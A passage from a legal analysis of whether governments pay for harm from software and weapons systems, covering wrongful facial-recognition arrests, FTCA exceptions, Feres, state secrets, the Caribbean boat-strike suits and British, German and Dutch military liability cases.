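Facial recognition software also learns from data, in this case large collections of photographs. Police typically use it to produce a ranked list of possible suspects, and a detective decides what to do with the list. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, in front of his family, for stealing watches. The software had compared a blurry image from a shop's camera with a police database, and Williams's old driving licence photo came ninth among the results. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. The police held him for about 30 hours.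 In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States.

Section 1983, a civil rights statute, allows people to sue local police officers for violating their constitutional rights, including by arresting them without probable cause. Officers have "qualified immunity" unless the right was clearly established at the time. An officer will usually argue that it was reasonable to rely on a witness who confirmed the match. In a case like Williams's, the plaintiff can reply that the software had selected someone who looked like the thief, so a witness who had seen only the video was likely to make the same mistake.

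Cities do not have qualified immunity, but unlike ordinary employers they are not automatically liable for what their employees do. In Monell (1978), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train officers can be enough if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger. The rule under the FTCA is nearly the opposite, since a deliberate policy can protect a federal agency from suit.

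Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024 for $300,000. The city also agreed that its police would not arrest anyone, or put anyone in a photo line-up, based solely on a facial recognition match. Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after a false match, also received $300,000.

### What made governments pay

None of these payments followed a court's finding at trial that officials had been negligent in designing or buying the software. In Michigan, a court ruling made damages possible and a settlement followed. In Australia, the first settlement came after the government conceded that a debt was unlawful, and the second came after a public inquiry. Dutch parents got their compensation scheme through the political process after the courts had failed them. The arrested men's claims were each large enough to interest a lawyer, and the cities settled.

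The fixed-rule systems harmed far more people than facial recognition did, but their errors were easier to prove. Anyone with the payslips could redo the Robodebt calculation by hand. Showing why a learned model gave someone a high score is much harder, and a government can argue that an official, not the model, made the decision. Dutch parents did not have to show why they had been selected, because their scheme compensated them for how the authority had treated them afterwards.

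### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

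This does little for people like the Dutch parents. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself or a purely financial loss such as a wrongly stopped benefit. A parent who developed depression might have a claim, but normally against the manufacturer rather than the authority that used the software.

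A public body that builds its own software might count as a manufacturer. In a 2001 case under the previous directive, a Danish public hospital had made a defective fluid that ruined a donated kidney before the transplant. The EU's Court of Justice held that the public authority running the hospital could not escape liability merely because the hospital had made the fluid for its own use and public funds had paid for the treatment. The new directive refers to a product's first use "in the course of a commercial activity", so it is uncertain whether a tax office's own software would qualify.

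The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants more. It covered fault-based claims, and the European Commission intended it to cover state liability too. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on fault and proof still apply.

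The EU's AI Act applies to public bodies, except for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It classifies many systems used for benefits and policing as high-risk. Authorities that use these systems will have to arrange human oversight, keep logs and assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people affected will often be able to demand an explanation of a decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The act does not create a right to damages, but a claimant may be able to use a breach as evidence of fault under national law, and the logs could supply some of the proof that victims of opaque software usually lack.

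For now, EU data protection law may be more useful to people harmed by an authority's software. It gives them a right to compensation for financial loss or distress caused by an organisation, including most public bodies, that processes their personal data unlawfully. In a 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that even a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage. The claimant must still show that the processing was unlawful. Many Dutch parents could have shown this, because the tax authority had used their nationality to judge the risk of fraud.

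## Can victims of a military system sue the United States?

A person injured by a US military system usually has to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which also covers harm from a federal agency's civilian software, but faces extra barriers. Congress wrote two into the act, exceptions for combat and for injuries abroad. Judges developed the others: a bar on claims by service members, the political question doctrine and the state secrets privilege. Injuries at sea come under different statutes, which do not contain the FTCA's list of exceptions. A Massachusetts case may show how much difference that makes.

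### The combatant activities exception

The FTCA bars claims that arise from the "combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". Congress left almost no record of what it meant by this. In 1948 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the exception covers violence and other activities "necessary to and in direct connection with actual hostilities". The court therefore let the owners of a clam farm sue over pollution from Navy ships that had returned from the Second World War.

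The leading case on the exception arose after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently, and sued several companies over the design of its Aegis combat system. The system was assisting a human crew, so the case did not involve an autonomous weapon.

The government first argued that the case was unfit for a court to decide. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Koohi v. United States*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) rejected this argument because courts had long heard claims about the careless operation of naval vessels. In 1900 the Supreme Court had even ruled that the Navy was wrong to seize two Spanish fishing boats during a war with Spain. It also helped that the relatives wanted only money, because awarding damages does not require a judge to tell commanders how to fight, as an injunction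 might.

The relatives still lost, because the court held that the combatant activities exception applied. Congress had not declared war on Iran, just as it had not in Korea or Vietnam, but Reinhardt read "time of war" to include any period in which the executive deliberately commits US forces to "hostile encounters on a significant scale with the military forces of another nation". The Navy's fighting with Iran in 1987 and 1988 met that test.

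He gave three main reasons for the exception. Fear of liability makes people careful, and Congress did not want soldiers to be overcautious in battle. Compensation is meant to do justice to innocent victims, but war produces so many that it would make little sense to pay only those injured by the carelessness of US forces. Tort law is also partly punitive, and few Americans would want to punish servicemen for harming enemy civilians while defending their own lives.

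The court also dismissed the claims against the makers of Aegis. It reasoned that US forces in an authorised operation owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, even if they have misidentified them. Holding the manufacturers liable would have created such a duty indirectly. The companies had designed Aegis away from combat, so this part of the ruling covers much more than the crew's decisions in battle.

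The concern about hesitation in combat is serious, though the law of armed conflict already requires soldiers to take precautions. The argument about punishment is much weaker, because under the FTCA the government pays, not the serviceman, and the act does not allow punitive damages. The number of victims makes lawsuits a poor way to compensate for a whole war, but it does not justify the government owing nothing for a mistake it has admitted.

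Critics can also object to how much misconduct the exception covers. Reinhardt wrote that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately, because the exception depends on the nature of the act, not on how well the military performed it. On that reading, the exception could protect the government from paying for a war crime.

### The foreign country exception

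The FTCA also excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". The act normally applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and Congress did not want the government's liability to depend on foreign law.

Lawyers used to avoid this exception by arguing that an injury abroad resulted from a careless decision at a headquarters in the United States. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2004, in a case about the abduction of a doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain. The US Drug Enforcement Administration had hired Mexicans to abduct him, and officials in California had planned the operation. The Court held that the exception bars every claim based on an injury suffered in a foreign country, wherever the wrongful act or omission took place.

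If a pilot in Nevada fires a missile at the wrong house in Yemen, or a programmer in California makes the error that causes a drone to do so, the victim's claim still arises in Yemen. The exception would bar claims by the farmer whom the patrol drone shot in a foreign war zone and by the families of the children killed in Minab, even if there had been no war. A US citizen injured by such a weapon while abroad would also be unable to sue.

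The main criticism is that the rule is broader than its purpose requires. If everyone who made the mistake was in the United States, a court could often apply the law of an American state. Congress could write a narrower rule, but the Court's reading of the present text is natural. The Court had already applied the exception in 1993 to Antarctica, which doesn't belong to any country.

### Feres and injured service members

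In Feres v. United States (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service", although the text of the FTCA seems to bar their suits only over combat in wartime. The widow of an officer brought one of the cases before the Court. He had died in a barracks fire in New York, allegedly because the Army had ignored an unsafe heating system. A soldier who said that Army surgeons had left a towel in his abdomen brought another.

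The Court noted that service members and their families already receive benefits without proving fault. It also thought the relationship between soldiers and the government should not depend on the tort law of whichever state they are in. Later judges put more weight on discipline, because a lawsuit might require soldiers to testify against their commanders about orders.

Judges have criticised Feres for decades, mainly because the Court added an exception that Congress had not written. In 1987 the Court voted five to four to apply it to the death of a Coast Guard helicopter pilot, although civilian air traffic controllers had allegedly made the mistake. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in dissent that Feres had been wrongly decided, and Justice Clarence Thomas has since urged the Court several times to reconsider it. In 2019 Congress allowed service members to bring medical malpractice claims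 to the Defense Department, but not in court.

The soldier shot by the patrol drone therefore probably cannot sue, even if the shooting happened during an exercise at home and the only careless person was a civilian programmer. Feres would also have blocked lawsuits by the families of the Americans killed at Dhahran after the Patriot system's software failed. The discipline argument is weak in both examples, since a court could examine a programming mistake without questioning any commander's orders. But courts do not normally ask whether discipline is at risk in a particular case.

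### The political question doctrine

Even if no exception applies, a court may dismiss the case because it raises a "political question". Judges use this doctrine when the Constitution gives a decision to Congress or the president, or when no legal standard exists for deciding it. The doctrine rests on the separation of powers, since judges lack the president's responsibility for national security and much of the president's information.

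On 20 August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa, President Clinton ordered a cruise missile strike on the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. US officials said the plant was connected with Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. Its owner, Salah Idris, denied this. By the time his case reached the full federal appeals court in Washington, he had stopped asking for money and wanted declarations that the failure to compensate him broke international law and that officials had defamed him.

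The court dismissed the case in 2010. It said judges can decide whether the government has legal authority to act but cannot review the wisdom of a decision to use military force. To decide whether the government owed Idris compensation, the judges would have had to ask whether the president had good grounds for attacking the plant.

In bin Ali Jaber v. United States, the same court extended this reasoning to a drone strike. In August 2012 missiles hit a group of men in a Yemeni village. The dead included Salem bin Ali Jaber, a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda, and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a police officer. Their relatives wanted a court to declare the killings unlawful under several rules, including a federal statute on extrajudicial killing, and did not ask for damages either. They argued that their case differed from El-Shifa because a court would only have to apply a statute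 to one strike, without judging US drone policy.

The court disagreed in 2017. It thought that deciding whether the strike was justified would still mean second-guessing the choice of target. Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one. In it she accepted that precedent required this result, but she called congressional oversight of drone strikes "a joke" and asked who would check the executive if judges would not.

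The relatives had the better argument on whether courts should hear claims that the government broke a statute. In El-Shifa, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the court, had agreed that Idris should lose, but because no law gave him a right to sue, not because the case raised a political question. A Just Security analysis of the boat-strike litigation explains that he worried the majority's approach would expand executive power in cases about whether the government had broken a statute. If Congress has forbidden certain killings, a court that refuses to apply the ban leaves the president free to ignore it. But a judge may need secret intelligence to decide whether a particular killing falls within the ban.

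Victims of foreign strikes who sue for money face the FTCA's exceptions. A separate statute waives immunity for many claims that do not seek money, but Reinhardt considered the Iran Air case suitable for a court because the plaintiffs sought money, and victims who ask only for a declaration cannot rely on that reasoning.

The doctrine can apply outside combat too. During a NATO exercise in 1992, the aircraft carrier USS *Saratoga* mistakenly fired two live missiles at a Turkish destroyer and killed five of its crew. Their relatives and the surviving sailors sued. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in 1997 because judges would have had to decide how the Navy should train its crews and how much risk to accept. That reasoning seems too broad, because a crew's misunderstanding of a drill looks more like ordinary negligence than like the decision to bomb El-Shifa.

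### The state secrets privilege

The government may also refuse to produce evidence if there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets, a test set by United States v. Reynolds (1953). In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued under the FTCA. The Air Force withheld its accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal although no judge had read the report, and the widows later settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

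The privilege is meant to stop an enemy from using a public trial to learn how a weapon works. The main criticism is that governments can use it to hide mistakes. In 2000, the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and appeared to contain nothing about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, because it thought the Air Force could reasonably have worried about revealing how the aircraft worked.

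Some cases end because the plaintiffs need evidence that is secret. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic close-in weapon system, the Phalanx, did not fire, and Navy investigators found that it had been on standby. *Feres* barred the families from suing the Navy, so some sued the companies that made and tested the Phalanx, alleging that it was defective. Two federal appeals courts dismissed their claims in 1991 and 1992 because the families could not prove a defect without secret information about what the system was designed to do.

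Those rulings are worrying for victims of autonomous weapons because the logs, test results and target profiles that would show why a machine fired at the wrong person are also what an enemy would need to deceive it. Judges could reduce the problem by reading the evidence in private, but the privilege can prevent them from relying on it.

### The boat strikes and the law of the sea

On 14 October 2025 a US missile destroyed a small boat travelling from Venezuela to Trinidad and killed all six people on board. According to their families, the dead included two Trinidadians, Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, who were returning home from fishing and farm work. The strike was part of a US campaign against alleged drug smugglers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. Grenada Chronicle's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026) cites a New York Times count of at least 249 people killed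 since September 2025.

Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister, Sallycar Korasingh, sued the United States in Massachusetts in January 2026. They do not claim that the weapon was autonomous or that software chose the target. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2026) cites a White House official's statement that drones launched from Navy ships have carried out most of the strikes, but it does not establish which aircraft fired this missile.

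The case matters because the FTCA does not cover claims that have a remedy in admiralty, the law of the sea. The families rely on two other statutes, both from 1920. The Death on the High Seas Act creates a claim for a death caused by a wrongful act more than three nautical miles from the US shore. The Suits in Admiralty Act waives the government's immunity where a private person could be sued in admiralty for the same thing. Just Security mentions an older case in which the court applied the Suits in Admiralty Act instead of the FTCA after a Navy jet accidentally released a missile that destroyed a ship.

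The Suits in Admiralty Act has no exceptions for combat, foreign countries or policy choices. The high seas are not a foreign country in any case. But several courts have held that the separation of powers requires reading into the act the FTCA's discretionary function exception, which protects policy choices. One of them is the First Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in Massachusetts.

#### What the government has argued so far

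In June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the original complaint. The *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) argues that no federal district is a proper venue for the families' suit. Under the Suits in Admiralty Act, plaintiffs must sue in a federal district where one of them lives or where the vessel or cargo is found. Burnley and Korasingh live in Trinidad, and they had not alleged that any US vessel was at fault.

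The government's reading fits the text well. An earlier draft of the law would also have allowed suits in the district nearest the incident, but Congress removed that option. The reading is harsh, because it could leave a foreigner with a valid claim and no court to bring it in. A few judges have avoided this result by letting foreigners sue in any district, though the government replies that most of those cases involved a different statute or did not decide the point.

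It also argued that the women had no standing. Only the "personal representative" of a dead person's estate can sue under the Death on the High Seas Act, and a court in Trinidad had not yet appointed either of them. This problem is easier to fix, because the *Memorandum* accepts that they have until October 2027 to sue.

The government's remaining argument concerned a second claim, brought under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. That statute does not waive the government's immunity. The government also argued that the Death on the High Seas Act displaces the claim because the Act provides the only remedy for a wrongful death at sea.

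In its motion, the government did not argue that the combatant activities or discretionary function exception applied, but it called its objections preliminary and did not give up those defences. It warned in the introduction that the case would draw the court into military and diplomatic questions that belong to the "political branches alone", and "could implicate the state secrets privilege". In arguing against the Alien Tort Statute claim, the government also wrote that Congress had created a system to compensate people "wrongfully killed on the high seas, including by the United States", a statement that may help the families later.

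#### The new complaint

Three weeks later the families dropped the Alien Tort Statute claim and added the Public Vessels Act of 1925 as another possible waiver of immunity. The act covers damage caused by a US public vessel, and it lets foreigners without a US residence sue in any district if the vessel is outside US waters. The *First Amended Complaint* argues that an aircraft launched from a Navy ship is legally part of the ship's equipment, and that the ship therefore caused the deaths. The act also requires reciprocity, so Trinidad must let Americans sue it in similar circumstances, which the families say it does.

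This may solve the problem of where to sue, but it makes the case more like Koohi, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the Public Vessels Act contains an implied exception for combat. That ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, and the families have a good argument against applying it. The government says it is fighting drug cartels, which are not the forces of another nation. The administration has also said that the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits how long a president can keep US forces in hostilities without Congress's approval, doesn't apply to these strikes, partly because, according to officials, the people on the boats could not endanger Americans. The government could still claim that the strikes happened in "time of war", since the two statutes are different, but it would have to explain why they were combat under one and not hostilities under the other.

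The discretionary function exception and the political question doctrine seem to be greater threats to the case. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit used both to dismiss a suit over a NATO operation in which a US warship fired on a fishing vessel hijacked by pirates. The attack killed a hostage, and the Navy then sank the vessel. The hostage's widow sued under the same three maritime statutes as the families in Burnley.

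The families can reply that the exception doesn't apply because officials had no discretion to break the federal law against murder. They can also cite Weir v. United States (2021), in which Jamaican fishermen sued over their detention on US Coast Guard ships. According to Just Security, the judge allowed claims about the conditions on board and thought courts were better suited to judge drug enforcement than military operations. But the government describes the boat strikes as military operations, and a court may be reluctant to decide whether that description is correct.

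No judge has ruled on these questions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burnley v. United States* records that the court closed the government's first motion on 2 July because the families had filed a new complaint. A week later it paused the case until the proceedings in Trinidad over the two men's estates are finished. The families will then file a third complaint, which the government is expected to move to dismiss. The pause was still in force in mid-November 2026. Even if the families win, the Death on the High Seas Act covers only financial losses, such as the support the men would have given their children, not grief.

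Another case may raise the issue of mistaken identity more directly. In November 2026, 17 Ecuadorian fishermen sued over an alleged US drone strike that injured members of their crew and destroyed their boat, according to ABC News' *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over drone strike* (2026). They say Ecuadorian authorities had already inspected the boat and found no drugs. Grenada Chronicle notes that the US military had denied involvement in similar incidents reported earlier, so these plaintiffs may first have to prove who attacked them.

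### What autonomy changes

If US forces launch an autonomous weapon in a battle and it selects the wrong target, the combatant activities exception almost certainly applies. Reinhardt wrote that it makes no difference whether the military's missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", or whether the military hits its intended target. The exception applies as long as the person who gives the order or fires the weapon is pursuing a military purpose. An operator who activates an autonomous weapon against enemy forces has such a purpose, even without knowing whom it will hit.

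A victim could try to avoid the exception by suing over careless programming or testing done in the United States before the war. The concern about hesitation in combat would not apply to such work. But the exception covers any claim "arising out of" combatant activities, and the injury would still have happened in combat. The Ninth Circuit's treatment of the companies that made Aegis also suggests the argument would fail.

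The exception would be harder to apply if nobody had meant to use the weapon. Suppose a software update activates a drone stored at a base in a war zone, and the drone shoots a delivery driver. Nobody ordered an attack or fired a weapon for a military purpose, and the update may be no more connected with hostilities than the pollution of the clam farm was. The government would argue that keeping weapons ready at the front is part of combat. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the foreign country exception would still apply if the driver was injured abroad.

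The fisherman shot by the patrol drone in peacetime is outside both of those exceptions. He would need one of the maritime waivers, and if the drone had flown from land, he could not easily argue that it was part of a ship. The drone's autonomy might help him with the political question doctrine, because nobody decided to shoot him and a court could examine the software without reviewing a president's choice of target. The government could answer that officials chose to deploy a drone with a known error rate, and that weighing such risks is a matter of policy.

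The resident near the test range in the United States probably has the best claim of the four. A test is not combat, even if the United States is at war elsewhere, because the test has no direct connection with the fighting. Courts have allowed comparable claims. In 1964 the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's liability for a collision between an airliner and an Air Force fighter on a training flight.

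The discretionary function exception would be the main obstacle for the resident. It would probably cover the decisions to test the drone, to use that range and to accept some risk to people nearby. Courts have applied it even to field tests of the toxic herbicide Agent Orange. The exception should not cover a technician's mistake in entering the wrong test boundary, since the Supreme Court has said that careless driving on official business is not a policy judgment. Breaking a mandatory range-safety rule would also fall outside it.

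The resident would still need evidence of what went wrong. The engineers' widows in Reynolds also sued over a test flight over American soil, but they could not get the accident report. If the drone's logs are secret, the resident may be able to prove the injury but not the typing error that caused it.

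## What do courts in other countries do with claims against their own forces?

The soldier shot by the patrol drone probably cannot sue in the United States because of the Feres rule, but a British soldier in the same position might get a trial. People have sued the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel over deaths their armed forces caused, and these countries limit liability quite differently. None of the cases involved an autonomous weapon. People chose the targets in all of them, though the leading British case was partly about tanks that lacked a device that automatically recognises friendly vehicles.

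### The United Kingdom

Before 1947, nobody could sue the Crown (the British state) in tort. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made it liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be, but section 10 barred most claims by service members injured on duty. Parliament suspended that section in 1987. The defence secretary can revive it for warlike operations abroad, but none has done so.

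Judges created the remaining barrier, combat immunity. It began with a 1940 case about a warship that had collided with a merchant ship. The High Court of Australia said that armed forces owe no duty of care during "active operations against the enemy", because no court could sensibly decide whether a sailor in a battle should have been more careful. The merchant ship's owners still won at trial. English courts adopted the doctrine in the 1990s but have interpreted it narrowly. In 2004 the English High Court refused to apply it to British peacekeepers who had fired on a car in Kosovo and killed two men, and held the Ministry of Defence liable.

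The leading case arose from the invasion of Iraq. On 25 March 2003, near Basra, the commander of a British tank saw hot spots in his thermal sight and took them for men moving around a bunker. He had lost his bearings and was looking back across a canal at another British tank, with soldiers on top of it. His second shell killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and injured two others.

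Allbutt's widow and the two survivors argued that, long before the invasion, the ministry should have fitted the tanks with automatic identification devices and equipment to show crews where they were aiming, and should have trained the crews better. They did not criticise the men who fired. The ministry replied that combat immunity covers any act or omission that leads to death or injury in combat.

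In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three. Lord Hope, writing for the majority, reasoned that it is reasonable to expect officials to take care when they train soldiers or choose equipment, because "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment".

The court was less sure about a second claim, from the family of Private Lee Ellis, who died when a roadside bomb hit his lightly armoured Land Rover in 2006. The vehicle's jamming equipment lacked a new component, which the army fitted to the other Land Rovers at the camp within days. Local commanders might have made some of the relevant decisions during active operations, so the judges left the question of combat immunity for trial, when there would be evidence.

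The court in *Smith* allowed these claims to continue but did not find the ministry negligent. Lord Hope warned against imposing unrealistic duties and thought courts should stay out of high-level decisions bound up with political judgment. Scorer (2013), in *The judicialisation of war?*, reports fierce criticism of the ruling, including one observer's view that it effectively destroyed combat immunity. That seems exaggerated, since soldiers who are fighting still owe no duty of care. But the critics have a point, because a good lawyer can trace many battlefield deaths to equipment the ministry failed to buy.

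#### Why the line matters for software

Officials and engineers make many of the decisions behind an autonomous weapon's shots well before any battle. In the Iran Air case, the Ninth Circuit protected the companies that designed Aegis because of how the Navy later used it. Under *Smith*, by contrast, a decision made away from combat is not immune just because its consequences appear there.

The line is harder to draw when the software changes during a war. If engineers issue an update overnight because the enemy has started disguising its trucks, they are under some of the pressure that justifies combat immunity. A court would need to know who approved the update, when, and how long it could safely have waited, much as in the Ellis claim. An army that retrains its software every day at the front could end up with more immunity than one that tests a fixed version at home, which would give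 armies a perverse incentive to retrain.

The British soldier's claim over faulty software could therefore overcome immunity. He would still have to prove that the ministry's testing or purchasing fell below a reasonable standard, and a policy decision to accept the risk would weaken his case.

The farmer shot in a foreign war zone would have more trouble suing. The claimants in *Smith* were soldiers and their families. A foreigner like him may also face a defence called Crown act of state. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that this defence blocks some tort claims over acts of high policy that the government authorised in military operations abroad. The farmer could argue that nobody authorised the drone to shoot him, but the government would answer that it had authorised the patrol.

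#### Six years to sue

A person in England normally has three years to sue over an injury, and a judge can allow a late claim. The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 removes the judge's discretion after six years for claims arising from military operations abroad. The six years run from the incident or from the date of knowledge, roughly when the claimant learned or should have learned the essential facts. The official *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 guidance* gives the limit for Human Rights Act claims as six years from the incident or 12 months from the date of knowledge, whichever is later.

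The limits apply equally to claims by British soldiers and local civilians, including claims under foreign law. Civilians are still likely to have more trouble meeting them, because they may have to find an English lawyer from a war zone. The government defended the limits by arguing that memories fade and that veterans should not face new proceedings over old wars indefinitely.

The date of knowledge could be hard to settle when software is involved. In injury claims, the time limit starts to run when claimants know enough to connect the harm with the conduct they complain about, even if they don't know that the conduct was negligent in law. Suppose the farmer's family knows at once that a British drone killed him, but learns from a leak eight years later that the ministry had known of a fault. The family would argue that they could not have connected the death with bad testing before the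 leak. The ministry would answer that the family knew whose drone it was and should have investigated.

### Germany

On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank a few kilometres from a German base. Its commander, Colonel Georg Klein, could see many people around the tankers on aerial infrared video, but could not tell who they were. An informant told the Germans by telephone that they were all insurgents. The American pilots overhead suggested flying low first to scatter the crowd. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. Many of the people were villagers who had come for free fuel, and some were children. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 142.

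Federal prosecutors closed the criminal case in 2010 because Klein had believed he was attacking only insurgents. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, and a woman who had lost her husband sued the German state for damages. They relied on official liability, the rule that the state must pay when an official culpably breaches a duty owed to someone else.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected their claim in 2016. It held that official liability does not apply to the armed forces' combat operations abroad. The court reasoned that the legislature had not had such operations in mind when it made the rule, and that extending the rule could expose Germany to unpredictable costs and make it a less useful ally. It therefore left any change to parliament. The court added that the claim would have failed anyway, because Klein had used the reconnaissance available to him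 and had not breached his duties.

The first of these grounds matters more to future victims, and it is open to doubt. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the case in 2020 but questioned whether such a blanket exclusion gave enough weight to fundamental rights. It let the result stand because the second ground was enough to support it, so its doubts have not changed the law.

Hanan also complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the criminal investigation. In Hanan v. Germany (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, partly because it had kept exclusive power to prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes in Afghanistan. It found unanimously that Germany had fulfilled that duty. The prosecutors knew who had ordered the strike and why people had died, and only had to establish what Klein had believed. The court did not decide whether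 the bombing was lawful. After an autonomous strike, an adequate investigation would presumably have to preserve the weapon's software and logs.

For now, a German court would probably dismiss the farmer's claim without examining the software, because the state is not liable in tort for combat abroad. His lawyers could try to avoid the 2016 ruling by suing over testing and purchasing decisions that officials made in Germany. No German court appears to have decided whether that would work.

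#### Ramstein and another state's drones

Another German case concerned strikes by the United States. Members of the bin Ali Jaber family, who failed to get an American court to review the 2012 strike that killed two of their relatives in Yemen, also sued Germany. Signals for US drones pass through Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany. The family wanted Germany to stop the United States from using the base for unlawful attacks, and did not ask for money. They relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution rather than Article 16, the international rule about aiding another state's wrongful act.

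According to German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), an appeal court in Münster found "factual indications" in 2019 that past strikes involving Ramstein had broken international law. It ordered the German government to take steps to ensure that future strikes complied with it. A higher court overturned that judgment in 2020 because it found that Germany had done enough through diplomacy.

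On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court also rejected the family's complaint. It accepted that Germany can have a concrete duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law (as quoted in English by Newsday). The court found that this case did not meet both conditions. It gave the government considerable room to decide whether the American view of who may be attacked was legally defensible.

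One mistaken strike would almost never satisfy the second condition. An autonomous weapon with a known error rate might come closer, because the same software would keep making the same mistakes. But the government could still take the view that a reasonable mistake does not violate the law of armed conflict, and the judges would probably defer to that view if they thought it defensible.

The first condition could become harder to meet. *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the family, explains that the United States needs the data that flows through Ramstein to control its drones in Yemen in real time. A drone that selects its own targets may not need a live link, so less human control over a strike could also mean a weaker connection to Germany.

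The court has since rejected a claim by a civilian in Gaza over German exports of tank components to Israel. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without limits* criticises the judges for treating the existence of a licensing system as enough protection. Under that approach, someone injured by exported targeting software would have little chance of challenging the licence in Germany.

### The Netherlands

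Dutch courts have been more willing to decide whether a military operation was lawful. In June 2007, during a battle in Afghanistan's Chora valley, Dutch forces bombed a walled family compound at about 4:30 a.m., while the people inside slept. Survivors sued, and the state replied that the Taliban had been firing from the compound.

Rechtbank Den Haag (2022), the district court in The Hague, rejected the state's argument that the claim was too late and held the state liable. More than 12 hours had passed since the last Taliban activity in the compound, and the court found that there was not enough data for "a reasonable commander" to regard it as a military target (translation by Courthouse News). Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan* reports that the Netherlands did not appeal and agreed to pay damages. The court treated a breach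 of the rule of distinction as a tort, which is much simpler for a victim than finding a way around combat immunity or the FTCA's exceptions.

#### The explosion in Hawija

The lawsuit over Hawija, in Iraq, is harder because the target was a real military one. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. The Dutch government accepts that at least 70 civilians died, while the peace organisation PAX puts the number at 85 or more. Eleven Iraqis sued the state. NL Times' *Iraqis sue Dutch State for 2015 bombing of residential area* (2022) reports that they had lost 11 relatives, nine of them children.

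The claimants' lawyers argue that the Dutch military could have known that the bombs might set off a huge second explosion and that many displaced people were living nearby. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state says it studied how people moved around the area and had an estimate that predicted damage to only one neighbouring building. But it would not show the court the target file or estimates from similar strikes, because most of this was classified American information.

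After a hearing in October 2023, the court told the state to provide more evidence for its claim that it had acted lawfully. Separate judges were to decide whether the state had good reasons for withholding documents. PAX welcomed the ruling but warned that the final judgment might still be based on incomplete information.

An official inquiry led by a former justice minister, Winnie Sorgdrager, has helped the victims' case. In a June 2026 debate, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, members of parliament summarised its findings. The Netherlands had knowingly taken a risk by understaffing its part of the mission's headquarters, and had failed to build up its own intelligence. The inquiry also found that the Ministry of Defence had obstructed efforts to find out what happened.

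One example was video that an F-16 filmed over Hawija the morning after the attack. For years the ministry could not find it, and told the inquiry that someone had recorded over it. It turned up in the ministry's archives in March 2025. A second inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden it deliberately, but losing a recording by accident can harm a claimant who needs it as much as hiding it would.

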